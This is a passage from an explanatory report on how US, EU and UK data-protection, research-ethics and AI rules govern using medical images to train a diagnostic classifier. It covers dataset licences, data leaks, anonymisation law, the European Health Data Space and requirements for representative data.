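In a request for public comments, NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause while it works out how researchers could keep and share such models, so teams should look for a newer notice before planning a release. The rule does not cover a pneumonia classifier, which is not generative and uses no genomic data.

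### All of Us and UK Biobank

All of Us and UK Biobank control how their data is used by keeping it on their own platforms. All of Us researchers must also complete training and sign a code of conduct. The programme's IRB does not consider their analyses human-subjects research, according to Li and colleagues, so these terms are the main control on what researchers do.

UK Biobank accepts applications from companies as well as universities if the research concerns health and is in the public interest. Its contract with researchers, the Material Transfer Agreement, also covers the code they publish. In its guidance, UK Biobank encourages researchers to share code but requires them to make sure it contains no private or sensitive information.

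Researchers have broken this rule many times, mostly by accident. The Guardian reported that researchers had uploaded data to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of diagnoses and hospital dates for more than 400,000 participants. The newspaper also identified one participant from two easily known facts. In reply, UK Biobank told participants that their personal information was safe and described steps to help researchers avoid such uploads and to remove data faster.

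The sale listings of April 2026 were deliberate. The UK technology minister, Ian Murray, said several sellers had advertised the data on the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping platforms (The National, 2026). At least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. None of them included names, addresses or telephone numbers, and the government believed nobody had bought them.

A review for UK Biobank's board traced the data to research projects whose members had downloaded them from the platform in breach of its policy. UK Biobank banned the people and the institutions responsible. The review recommended nine changes, including a security team to look for exposed data, audits to confirm that researchers have deleted old copies, and an end to downloads of individual records. It also found that UK Biobank had taken too long to contact participants.

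This case shows the limits of vetting, because the data came from projects that UK Biobank had approved. The planned "airlock" would check files before they leave the platform and stop anyone from downloading records, whatever their intentions. It will probably also affect AI teams, because model weights are files that must leave the platform before anyone else can use them.

| Data | Training a model | Releasing the weights | Commercial use |
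|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet credentialed data | Allowed for scientific research | No clause, but MIMIC's makers ask for the same agreement | Doubtful without written permission |
| NIH controlled-access genomic data, for generative models | Allowed if NIH approves the use | Only to collaborators who are approved users | Depends on the participants' consent |
| All of Us | Allowed on its platform | Ask the programme before training | Ask the programme before training |
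| UK Biobank | Allowed on its platform in an approved project | Likely to need an output check | Open to companies for health research in the public interest |

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

A US Justice Department rule, 28 CFR 202, limits who may receive large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It took effect in April 2025 and aims to keep such data from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and from companies and people with specified ties to those countries. Unlike HIPAA and the Common Rule, it applies even to data that are de-identified or encrypted.

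The rule applies once the data cover more than a set number of people in the United States, counted over the previous 12 months:

- 100 people for genomic data
- 1,000 people for other large-scale molecular data, such as protein measurements
- 1,000 people for biometric identifiers
- 1,000 devices for precise location
- 10,000 people for health or financial data
- 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number.

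If a dataset combines several types, the lowest threshold applies. Most well-known medical datasets are far above 10,000 patients.

Above a threshold, a US organisation may not sell or license the data to anyone the rule covers. It may hire a covered supplier or employee, or accept a covered investor, only if it follows federal security requirements. It may not give any of them access to genomic or other molecular data. A US company that sells or licenses bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country must also get the buyer to agree not to pass the data on to a covered country or person.

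The rule does not apply to work done under a federal grant or contract, to some data that the FDA or a foreign regulator needs to authorise a product, or to clinical investigations that the FDA regulates or that support an FDA application. Data in unrestricted, open-access repositories do not count as sensitive. The Justice Department has said that the rule does not cover research partnerships in which nobody pays or gives anything else of value for the data.

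A data holder's terms can be stricter than the rule. NIH, for example, bars institutions in the listed countries from its controlled-access repositories, whoever funds their research. A team therefore has to check the holder's terms even if an exception to the rule covers its project.

The rule can also apply to a model. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and sells access to it worldwide, including to people the rule covers. The Justice Department treats this as a prohibited sale of the data because the company knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to obtain the training data.

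### Copies without their original terms

Many developers get medical datasets from Kaggle or Hugging Face, where any user can upload a copy. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) studied 30 popular datasets, ten of them medical, and the copies on these sites. They found vague licences, duplicates and missing documentation. The copies often include only the images and disease labels, and omit the patients' age and sex and the ID numbers that show which images belong to the same person. Without those numbers, a developer may put images of the same patient in both the training set and the test set.

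*DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 brain tumour datasets on Hugging Face. It compared datasets whose licences forbid commercial use and altered versions with datasets that had looser licences or none and did not mention an earlier source in their descriptions. Some of the images were identical, and reused images were more common in the datasets with looser or missing licences.

However, one of the strictly licensed datasets was newer than the others and may have been assembled from them. The results still show that the licence on a reposted copy is poor evidence of the owner's terms, which may be stricter or looser. An uploader who had no right to share the images cannot give that right to anyone else. The researchers chose which datasets to compare, so their results do not show how common the problem is across the site.

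### Merged collections

Teams that need more data often merge many public datasets into one. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured how much such datasets overlap, using 564,885 3D scans from 1,034 public sources. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave each scan a 4,096-bit fingerprint. They treated two scans as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in no more than 100 bits. The team found further duplicates by adjusting the method for particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand.

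They found 118,487 duplicate pairs in total. Removing the extra copies left 524,250 scans, a reduction of 7.2%. For part of the analysis, they counted 782 small datasets from one brain-imaging site as a single dataset, which left 253 datasets. Of these, 136 overlapped with at least one other.

The true overlap is probably larger. Of the pairs checked by eye, 989 of the 1,000 that the method had flagged were real duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged. Many of these missed duplicates were different versions of the same scan, so they showed the same patient.

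Having the same scans in both training and testing is a greater danger than losing 7.2% of the training set, which would matter little on its own. For example, two collections of CT scans, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas, both include an older dataset called AutoPET. A team that trained on one and tested on the other would be testing partly on scans used to train its model.

Merging datasets also combines their legal terms. If one source in a collection forbids commercial use, a new licence on the whole collection does not remove that condition. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short, machine-readable record that lists each source, its licence, and how the makers handled duplicates. Their website lets users compare their own scans with about 526,000 fingerprints without uploading the images.

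### Datasets of unknown origin

Some popular datasets have no traceable source. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two tables of patient data on Kaggle, one about stroke and one about diabetes, against nine items on data sources from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. Both scored zero, and nobody could establish when, where, why or how the data were collected.

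They nevertheless found 125 published studies that had built clinical prediction models on these tables. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The models were also cited in 86 review articles, so readers may come across the results without learning that the data came from Kaggle.

Basic checks would have raised doubts. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for hospital records. Papers that used the stroke data attributed it to incompatible sources, including clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and health records from the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett challenged one paper, an author replied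 by citing 25 others that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the challenged paper.

By July 2026 journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, according to the researchers' university, QUT (2026). That is about 6% of the studies the researchers found, though some publishers were still investigating. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where data come from, that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, and that the two tables did not break its terms.

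The same article describes a set of photographs, supposedly of stroke patients, that included Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney. Many of the others showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Researchers had used the set to train a model for detecting strokes. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that *Scientific Reports* retracted their paper in June and removed its text to protect the people pictured, and that at least two other papers published in 2026 used the dataset.

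The people pictured had the least protection of anyone discussed in this section, with no consent form, review board or access agreement. Kaggle removed the photographs over copyright.

### The pneumonia team's two datasets

If the team's 100,000 training images come with terms like those of the NIH chest X-rays, and its 5,000 test images come from PhysioNet under the credentialed agreement, the two sets need different treatment.

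The training images present few legal difficulties. The team could train on them, release the weights and sell the classifier as long as it credits the source. It should download the files from NIH or a host that NIH names, save a dated copy of the terms, and check that the files still include the patient ID numbers. If it started from a reposted copy, it should compare the numbers of images and patients with those in the original.

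The test images are harder to use. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a set of this kind with over 220,000 studies. The terms it gives are close to PhysioNet's current agreement. Recipients may not share the data or try to re-identify anyone, and they must publish the code behind any paper that uses the data. Everyone on the team who opens the images needs their own access, and the team cannot give the files to a company it sets up to sell the classifier.

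Testing the classifier and publishing the result is scientific research, but using the result to win customers or support an FDA application may not be, so the team should ask PhysioNet before the test whether it allows those uses. The team should also decide whether it can accept the duty to contribute its code, which a company might prefer to keep secret. If PhysioNet says no or the team can't accept that duty, the team could pay a hospital for test images under a contract that allows commercial use. It would then need to check again whether the project involves human subjects.

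The team should use the 5,000 images only for testing. If it adjusted the model to score better on them, the weights would partly derive from PhysioNet data, and the request to share such models only under the original agreement would apply to the product.

The bulk-data rule is unlikely to affect the first version. The training images are openly available, and the 5,000 test images come from at most 5,000 people, which is below the rule's threshold of 10,000. Selling the classifier abroad would not transfer the images, because it returns only a score. That would change if the company later collected X-rays from its customers to retrain the model. Once it held records of more than 10,000 Americans, it could not let a Chinese firm label them without meeting the federal security requirements, even if the hospitals had removed every name.

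## Reusing the same data under European and UK law

Suppose a university in Dublin joins the pneumonia project and copies the 100,000 training images to its own servers. The American university has found that the project is not human-subjects research, and the source hospital removed every identifier on HIPAA's list. Neither fact determines how the law in Ireland treats the images. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers personal data handled by organisations in the EU, even if every patient is American.

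Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If the images meet that definition, the Dublin researchers need a legal basis for using them, must respect certain patient rights, and need a further legal ground for sending the files back across the Atlantic. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous images.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

Under the GDPR, a hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately has pseudonymised its data. The hospital still holds personal data, because it can use the key to re-identify patients. Data are anonymous only if nobody in them is identifiable by any "means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by anyone else. HIPAA's Safe Harbor has no equivalent test.

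The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, is updating the 2014 advice on this test from its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. Its draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), was open to comments until October 30, so the details may still change.

In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

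According to the EU's Court of Justice, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if it is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or is against the law. The EDPB adds that a ban in a contract does not count as a ban in law. A contract can support technical protections but cannot replace them. In the US, by contrast, OHRP accepts an agreement never to release the key as a reason to treat coded data as involving no human subjects. PhysioNet's users also promise by contract not to re-identify anyone, but that promise would carry limited weight in Europe.

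Even a legal ban may not be enough if evidence shows that people ignore it. The EDPB would consider whether anyone enforces the ban, whether people gain from breaking it, and whether they have broken it in comparable situations. Anyone arguing that the law protects a large health dataset would now have to account for the UK Biobank listings of April 2026.

### Testing the training images

The EDPB proposes three criteria. If data meet all of them, the holder can safely treat the data as anonymous.

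- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record to other information about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something specific to one person that could affect them and that general knowledge about the population would not reveal.

The training images fail the first criterion because the EDPB counts images as part of a record and no two chest X-rays are the same. They probably fail the other two too, because someone with a named X-ray could use a matching network like Packhäuser's to find that patient's images in the dataset and read the disease labels.

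Data that fail a criterion are not automatically personal. Whether they are personal also depends on who could realistically single out a patient, and the answer can differ from one holder to another. The source hospital has the original records, so by European standards the copy it strips of identifiers would still be personal data when the hospital holds it. Under HIPAA, the same copy is de-identified for everyone, including the hospital.

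A European hospital that wanted to put such images online would have to consider everyone likely to download them. In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could work out from a press release, because they were among its intended readers. The audience for an open dataset includes insurers and image-storage companies that hold X-rays labelled with patients' names. The hospital would therefore probably be publishing personal data, even if it had removed all 18 of HIPAA's identifiers.

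The images may well be anonymous in the Dublin university's hands if it has no named X-rays of these patients and no practical way to get any. But if it is likely to pass the images on to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the EDPB would treat the images as personal data for the recipient, for the transfer, and indirectly for the university.

One identifiable patient can also change the status of the whole collection. The EDPB wants a holder to treat a mixed dataset as personal data unless it handles the identifiable part separately, so a single name printed in the corner of an X-ray matters more under European law than under US law. The EDPB also tells controllers not to describe data as "de-identified" if people in them are still identifiable. The description that comes with an American dataset is therefore poor evidence of its status in Europe, and the Dublin researchers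 should write down their own assessment and revisit it as technology improves.

### EDPS v SRB

The idea that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another rests largely on a judgment that arose from the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, but Deloitte did not have the key linking the codes to the names.

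Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found against the SRB. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on September 4, 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

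Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarises the three points the Court decided. First, the comments related to the people who wrote them because the comments expressed personal opinions. Second, whether coded data are personal depends on the context, including the recipient's means of identifying people. Third, a controller's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on the controller's own position when it collects the data, so the SRB should have named Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

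The EDPB's draft applies this reasoning to a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The institute decides how to use the data and never returns them, so the EDPB assesses whether the data are personal from the institute's point of view. The hospital must still protect its copy and tell patients about the institute, even if the institute will never learn their names.

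The result would be different if the institute worked on the hospital's instructions. If a hospital hires a company to outline lung shadows, the data are personal for the company whenever they are personal for the hospital, even if the company could not identify a patient. Otherwise, hospitals could escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* says the judgment departs from the earlier assumption, at European level, that coded data are personal whenever anybody holds the key. That assumption was simpler to apply, and it protected patients from recipients who underestimated their own ability to identify them. The new approach is closer to the Common Rule, which also considers what a particular investigator could find out. But European reviewers must consider help the recipient could get from others, such as a contractor it could hire to match the records, and they can't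 rule out such help on the basis of a contract alone.

### Legal bases for health research

If the Dublin university concludes that its images are personal data, it needs two legal grounds for using them. The first comes from Article 6 of the GDPR, which covers all personal data. A public university would normally rely on its task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the patients' interests. Either could instead ask for consent.

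The second comes from Article 9, which forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is the patient's explicit consent. Another covers scientific research, but it must be based on an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Because much of this law is national, a project that is lawful in one member state may have to meet further requirements in another. Ireland's health research regulations make explicit consent the normal safeguard. A researcher who cannot get it has to persuade a national committee that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the public interest in requiring consent. For a team with data on 30,000 unnamed American patients, applying to that committee would be the only realistic route.

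The GDPR makes reuse easier by treating further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, provided that the required safeguards are in place. A hospital still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to anonymise patient records, although the EDPB presumes that the original basis covers this if anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

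In April 2026 the EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on scientific research (EDPB, 2026). They cover commercial research, AI and the reuse of data, but not the specific rules on health data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026). A medical AI team therefore still has to look to national law for those rules, which are the hardest part of its question.

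### When a trained model is anonymous

A model trained on personal data may itself contain personal data, in which case sharing the model means sharing the data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB about this, and it replied in Opinion 28/2024. EDPB (2024) rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous and left the decision to national authorities, case by case. A model counts as anonymous if two things are both very unlikely:

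- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

The pneumonia classifier would probably pass, because it returns only a score and its training images are already public. If the developer had trained it on private scans from a tuberculosis clinic, an attacker who discovered that a named person's X-ray was in the training set would learn that the person had been a patient there. A model that writes radiology reports would need much more testing.

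The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation suggests a way to test whether a conclusion about a patient depends on that patient's own record. The data holder can produce the output with and without the record and compare what an outsider could infer from each version. If both support the same conclusion, it came from general patterns. The draft describes this for anonymised data in general, but a developer could apply it to a model by retraining without one patient's images and checking whether the model's score for that patient barely changes. Retraining 30,000 times would be wasteful, so the developer would have to sample patients, preferably those with rare conditions, whom a model is more likely to memorise.

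The classification also matters if a developer trained a model unlawfully. The EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use if the finished model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data. The developer could still face a penalty for the breach.

Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the EDPB left special categories of data, which include health data, outside the Opinion's scope. The two-part test is general enough to apply to medical models, but the Opinion does not resolve whether a developer could lawfully train one on patients' records.

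### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the relative approach into the GDPR, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

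The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026 that a definition should state what personal data are rather than what they are not, and that the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law through secondary legislation (IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

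The member states also rejected it. Their negotiating position of October 21, 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until it adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The agreement that EU leaders had asked for by the end of 2026 will therefore be late.

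The package could still change the rules for medical AI without changing the definition. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, would confirm that a company can develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests and that scientific research can serve commercial ends. Both points would help a team that hopes to sell a classifier. The draft's exception for sensitive data in AI training covers only data that end up there incidentally, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer who deliberately uses health data to train a pneumonia classifier would still need another ground under Article 9.

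For now, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*. A team that signs a long contract for European data should not assume the Commission's wording will become law.

### The European Health Data Space

A separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), will change how researchers get European health records. It sets up the European Health Data Space, with rules for secondary use across all member states. Hospitals can usually refuse access at present, but they and other data holders will have to make data available to applicants who obtain a permit.

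Each member state must have at least one health data access body, a public authority that handles applications. SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health service's digital agency, explains that from 2029 data holders will have to describe their datasets every year, and that researchers will be able to search the descriptions in national catalogues. A developer looking for chest X-rays would find a suitable dataset there and apply to the access body, stating a purpose. The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can issue a permit for up to ten years. The holder then delivers the data to the body, and the applicant pays a fee.

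The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* lists the permitted purposes, which include research, innovation, policy-making, patient safety and official statistics. The Regulation expressly counts training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, as part of scientific research related to health. It forbids using the data for advertising, for decisions that harm individuals, or to set someone's insurance terms. A company can therefore get a permit to develop a product for hospitals, but not to work out which patients to charge more for insurance.

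Applicants receive anonymised data unless they can show that they need pseudonymised records, in which case the access body must not give them the key. They may work on pseudonymised data only in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot download personal data. A developer who trains a model there will therefore need to show that the model's weights contain no personal data before taking them out. The Regulation also supplies the Article 9 exception, so the developer would have to show only an Article 6 basis for its own use.

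Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. An opt-out does not stop projects that already have a permit. Under strict conditions, member states may also let public bodies use the records of patients who have opted out for certain important public purposes.

The Regulation entered into force on March 26, 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 26, 2029. Those for genomic data, clinical trial data and research cohorts apply from March 2031. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* also gives the 2031 date for medical images, but in the Regulation that date applies to exchanging images for a patient's own care. X-rays in patients' electronic records should be available for secondary use from 2029. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million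 or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The UK route

When the UK left the EU, it kept a version of the GDPR with the same basic definition of personal data. Judgments of the Court of Justice no longer bind UK courts, but the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, already accepted that data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. It suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without specialist skills who tries to identify someone using the internet, libraries and public records. Some of the attackers in the EDPB's draft are more capable, including foreign intelligence agencies, though the EDPB does not expect every data holder to plan for them.

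Research review is a separate matter. A project that involves patients or data from the National Health Service (NHS) in England or Wales generally needs approval from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which works with its Welsh counterpart. The HRA checks that a study is lawful and properly run, and gets an opinion from a research ethics committee if the study needs one. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements and recognise each other's reviews. A team that downloads an American dataset and involves no NHS organisation does not need HRA approval, though its university may want to review the project.

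In the UK, a research ethics committee does not normally have to review a study that only reuses information from ordinary care if the research team cannot identify the patients. This resembles a US finding that a project has no human subjects. The two systems can differ when a clinician joins the team. UK staff who research their own patients' existing records can also avoid committee review if they analyse anonymised or pseudonymised data. In the US, a radiologist who keeps the key linking the data to patients and helps with the research makes the project human-subjects research, even if it then qualifies for an exemption.

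Researchers outside the care team who need to see identifiable records must have each patient's consent or special legal permission, because doctors owe patients a duty of confidentiality separate from data protection law. In England and Wales, the HRA can grant that permission on the advice of its Confidentiality Advisory Group, usually when asking for consent is impracticable and anonymised data would not be enough. A research ethics committee must also review the study. Patients in England can opt out of such uses, but the opt-out does not cover anonymous data.

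Since 2022, government policy in England has favoured giving researchers access to data in secure data environments over sending out copies. Approved researchers log in to an NHS platform, analyse records there, and take away only results that staff have checked. NHS England runs a national platform, and there are also regional ones. In April 2025 the government and the charity Wellcome announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, intended to give researchers one place to apply. As in Europe, a developer should ask before training whether model weights can be exported from the platform and who decides.

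### Three datasets compared

The table covers the open training images and two versions of a set of coded hospital scans. In the second row, the hospital keeps the key and has agreed never to release it, while in the third, a radiologist on the research team has the key. The US entries are for federally funded research and leave out the FDA's rules. In the UK entries, any coded scans come from the NHS.

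| Dataset | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chest X-rays without names | De-identified if they meet HIPAA's standard, and no human subjects | Personal for the source hospital, possibly anonymous for a team that could not match them to named X-rays | Possibly anonymous for the team, with no HRA approval if no NHS body takes part |
| Coded scans, key withheld from the team | No human subjects | Personal for the hospital, possibly anonymous for an independent team | Possibly anonymous for the team, with HRA approval but normally no ethics committee |
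| Coded scans, key held by a team member | Human subjects, with IRB review unless an exemption applies | Personal health data, needing grounds under Articles 6 and 9 | Personal health data, with an ethics committee unless the care team is researching its own patients |

The pneumonia team could avoid these questions by having the Dublin researchers write code and test it on invented images, while the American researchers run it on the real ones. Giving the Dublin researchers a remote login to the American server would still raise them, because viewing personal data on a screen counts as processing under the GDPR.

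## Finding out which representativeness requirements apply

A team can satisfy every rule described so far without showing that the people in its images resemble the people its classifier is for. Other rules and recommendations address representativeness, and their force varies greatly. Some are laws that can keep a product off the market. A regulator's guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the regulator's staff some other way. Funders can withhold money, and journals can reject papers. A voluntary standard matters only when a buyer, funder or journal insists on it.

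A university team usually chooses its data years before any of these laws applies to its work, and by then switching to different data may be too expensive.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains the most explicit legal requirement for representative data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems and binds the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market under their own name. The provider must train, validate and test the system on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people, place and setting the system is intended for. The provider must also record where the data came from, look for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

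Article 10 sets no minimum numbers. A provider can meet the requirement by combining datasets, so a dataset from one hospital is acceptable if others make up for what it lacks. Whether the data is "sufficiently representative" depends on the system's intended purpose. A set of 100,000 X-rays from an American research hospital might be sufficient for a system used in a similar hospital but not for one used in rural clinics in Portugal.

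Medical software is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. EU device rules require this assessment for most diagnostic software, so the pneumonia classifier would need it.

The EU has postponed these requirements. In Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law firm explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, sets two dates:

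- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a list that includes software for triaging emergency patients
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

The main reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies need to show compliance. Until they do, there is no agreed test for whether a dataset is representative enough.

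According to Cooley, a model lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes materially. A pneumonia classifier that went on sale in the EU in 2027 could therefore avoid Article 10 until its maker made such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and this might apply to software sold to public hospitals.

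Most of the Act's high-risk requirements could also stop applying directly to medical devices. The 2026 amendments made this change for machinery by moving it to a different part of the Act, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate revision of the device rules.

The Act does not cover research and development before a product goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. But Article 10 applies to the data used to develop the system, so a company that buys the university's classifier would have to show that the university's data choices comply. Otherwise, it could not lawfully sell the classifier in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

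To compare accuracy between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. The Act lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, under safeguards. The Commission wanted to relax the conditions, but the final text allows the use only where it is strictly necessary. Cooley notes that the final text also covers systems that are not high-risk.

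### US rules with legal force

The United States has no general law like Article 10, but the FDA's rules for particular kinds of device can include requirements about data. The pneumonia classifier would probably fall under 21 CFR 892.2090, which covers software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease in medical images. The developer must test the software on enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other illnesses and images taken in different ways, to estimate its performance in each one. The rule does not name race or sex, and this requirement applies to test data, not training data. A developer who does not meet the requirement cannot get clearance under this rule.

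Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money, such as Medicare payments, have a separate duty under 45 CFR 92.210, part of the rules that implement the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything from a paper scoring chart to an AI model. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure one of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

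The duty to search probably would not cover the pneumonia classifier, because its only input is an X-ray. This is a weakness in the rule, since algorithms can infer attributes such as race without being trained to, as Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. The hospital would have no specific duty to look for discrimination in its use of the classifier, but the general ban would still apply if that use discriminated against a group of patients.

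The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can ultimately cut off a hospital's federal funds. In April 2025, however, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate. When a classifier works worse for one group, the cause is usually an unintended flaw in the data, so the order affects the cases this rule was most likely to cover.

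Section 92.210 does not require representative data. A hospital could comply by finding out that a tool is unreliable for women over 80 and telling its doctors not to rely on the tool for those patients.

### Guidance from the FDA and its partners

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. One is that the people in clinical studies and datasets should represent the intended patient population in characteristics such as age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity, and that the sample should be large enough for the results to generalise. Another is that training data should be independent of test data. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, adopted its own version in January 2025. It kept both principles and put more stress on defining the device's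 intended use first.

The principles fill only a few pages and give no method for checking a dataset. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes further. It recommends that a company applying to sell such software describe who is in the training and test data, explain how those people compare with the intended patients, and report performance by subgroup. It also suggests ways to tell users about the software's limits.

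The January 2025 document is a draft for public comment, so companies should check for a final version before preparing an application. Even final guidance would not be law, so a company that leaves out the subgroup results has broken no rule. But FDA reviewers can ask for the results and put the application on hold until the company provides them. A company with a test set from one hospital might then have to find new images from several other hospitals.

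### NIH's inclusion policy

NIH requires the clinical research it funds to include women and members of racial and ethnic minority groups, unless the researchers can justify leaving them out. Congress made this a legal requirement in 1993, and in 2019 NIH extended its policy to people of all ages. Applicants describe whom they plan to enrol, outside reviewers judge the plan, and NIH can withhold the grant until the plan is acceptable. Researchers then report whom they enrolled.

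The policy applies only to human-subjects research that does not fall under exemption 4. The university found that the pneumonia project has no human subjects, so the policy does not apply to it even though NIH funds it. An NIH-funded researcher must justify the mix of people when interviewing 30 pneumonia patients, but not when training a model on 30,000 patients' X-rays. Grant reviewers could still criticise the choice of data as a weakness in the application.

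### Journals and voluntary standards

Reporting guidelines are checklists, written by researchers, of what a paper should disclose. They carry more weight when a journal asks authors to submit a completed copy. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 main items for studies of prediction models, including models that diagnose disease. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should state where the development and test data came from, why they chose them and how representative they are. They should also mention known health inequalities, explain any steps they took to make the model fair, and report performance in key subgroups.

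Other checklists cover related kinds of study. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers the accuracy of diagnostic tests that use AI, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. The pneumonia team could reasonably use any of the three, and the journal's instructions will usually determine which one.

A team can satisfy these checklists with unrepresentative data if it describes the data honestly. Enforcement is also weak. Journals have published many studies built on Kaggle's untraceable stroke and diabetes tables. Some of those papers probably predate the checklist, but peer reviewers could still have asked which hospital the patients came from.

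The STANDING Together recommendations are also voluntary. Alderman and colleagues, who published them, intend them to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist. A hospital could still make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a purchasing contract.

### Diversity action plans

US policy on these questions changed sharply after January 2025, and diversity action plans were among the first requirements affected. In 2022 Congress required companies that run certain late-stage drug trials and device studies to submit these plans, which give the FDA enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity and explain how the companies will reach them. The requirement takes effect 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024 and took it off its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes on diversity, equity and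 inclusion. In February 2025 a federal court ordered health agencies to restore deleted pages, and the draft returned.

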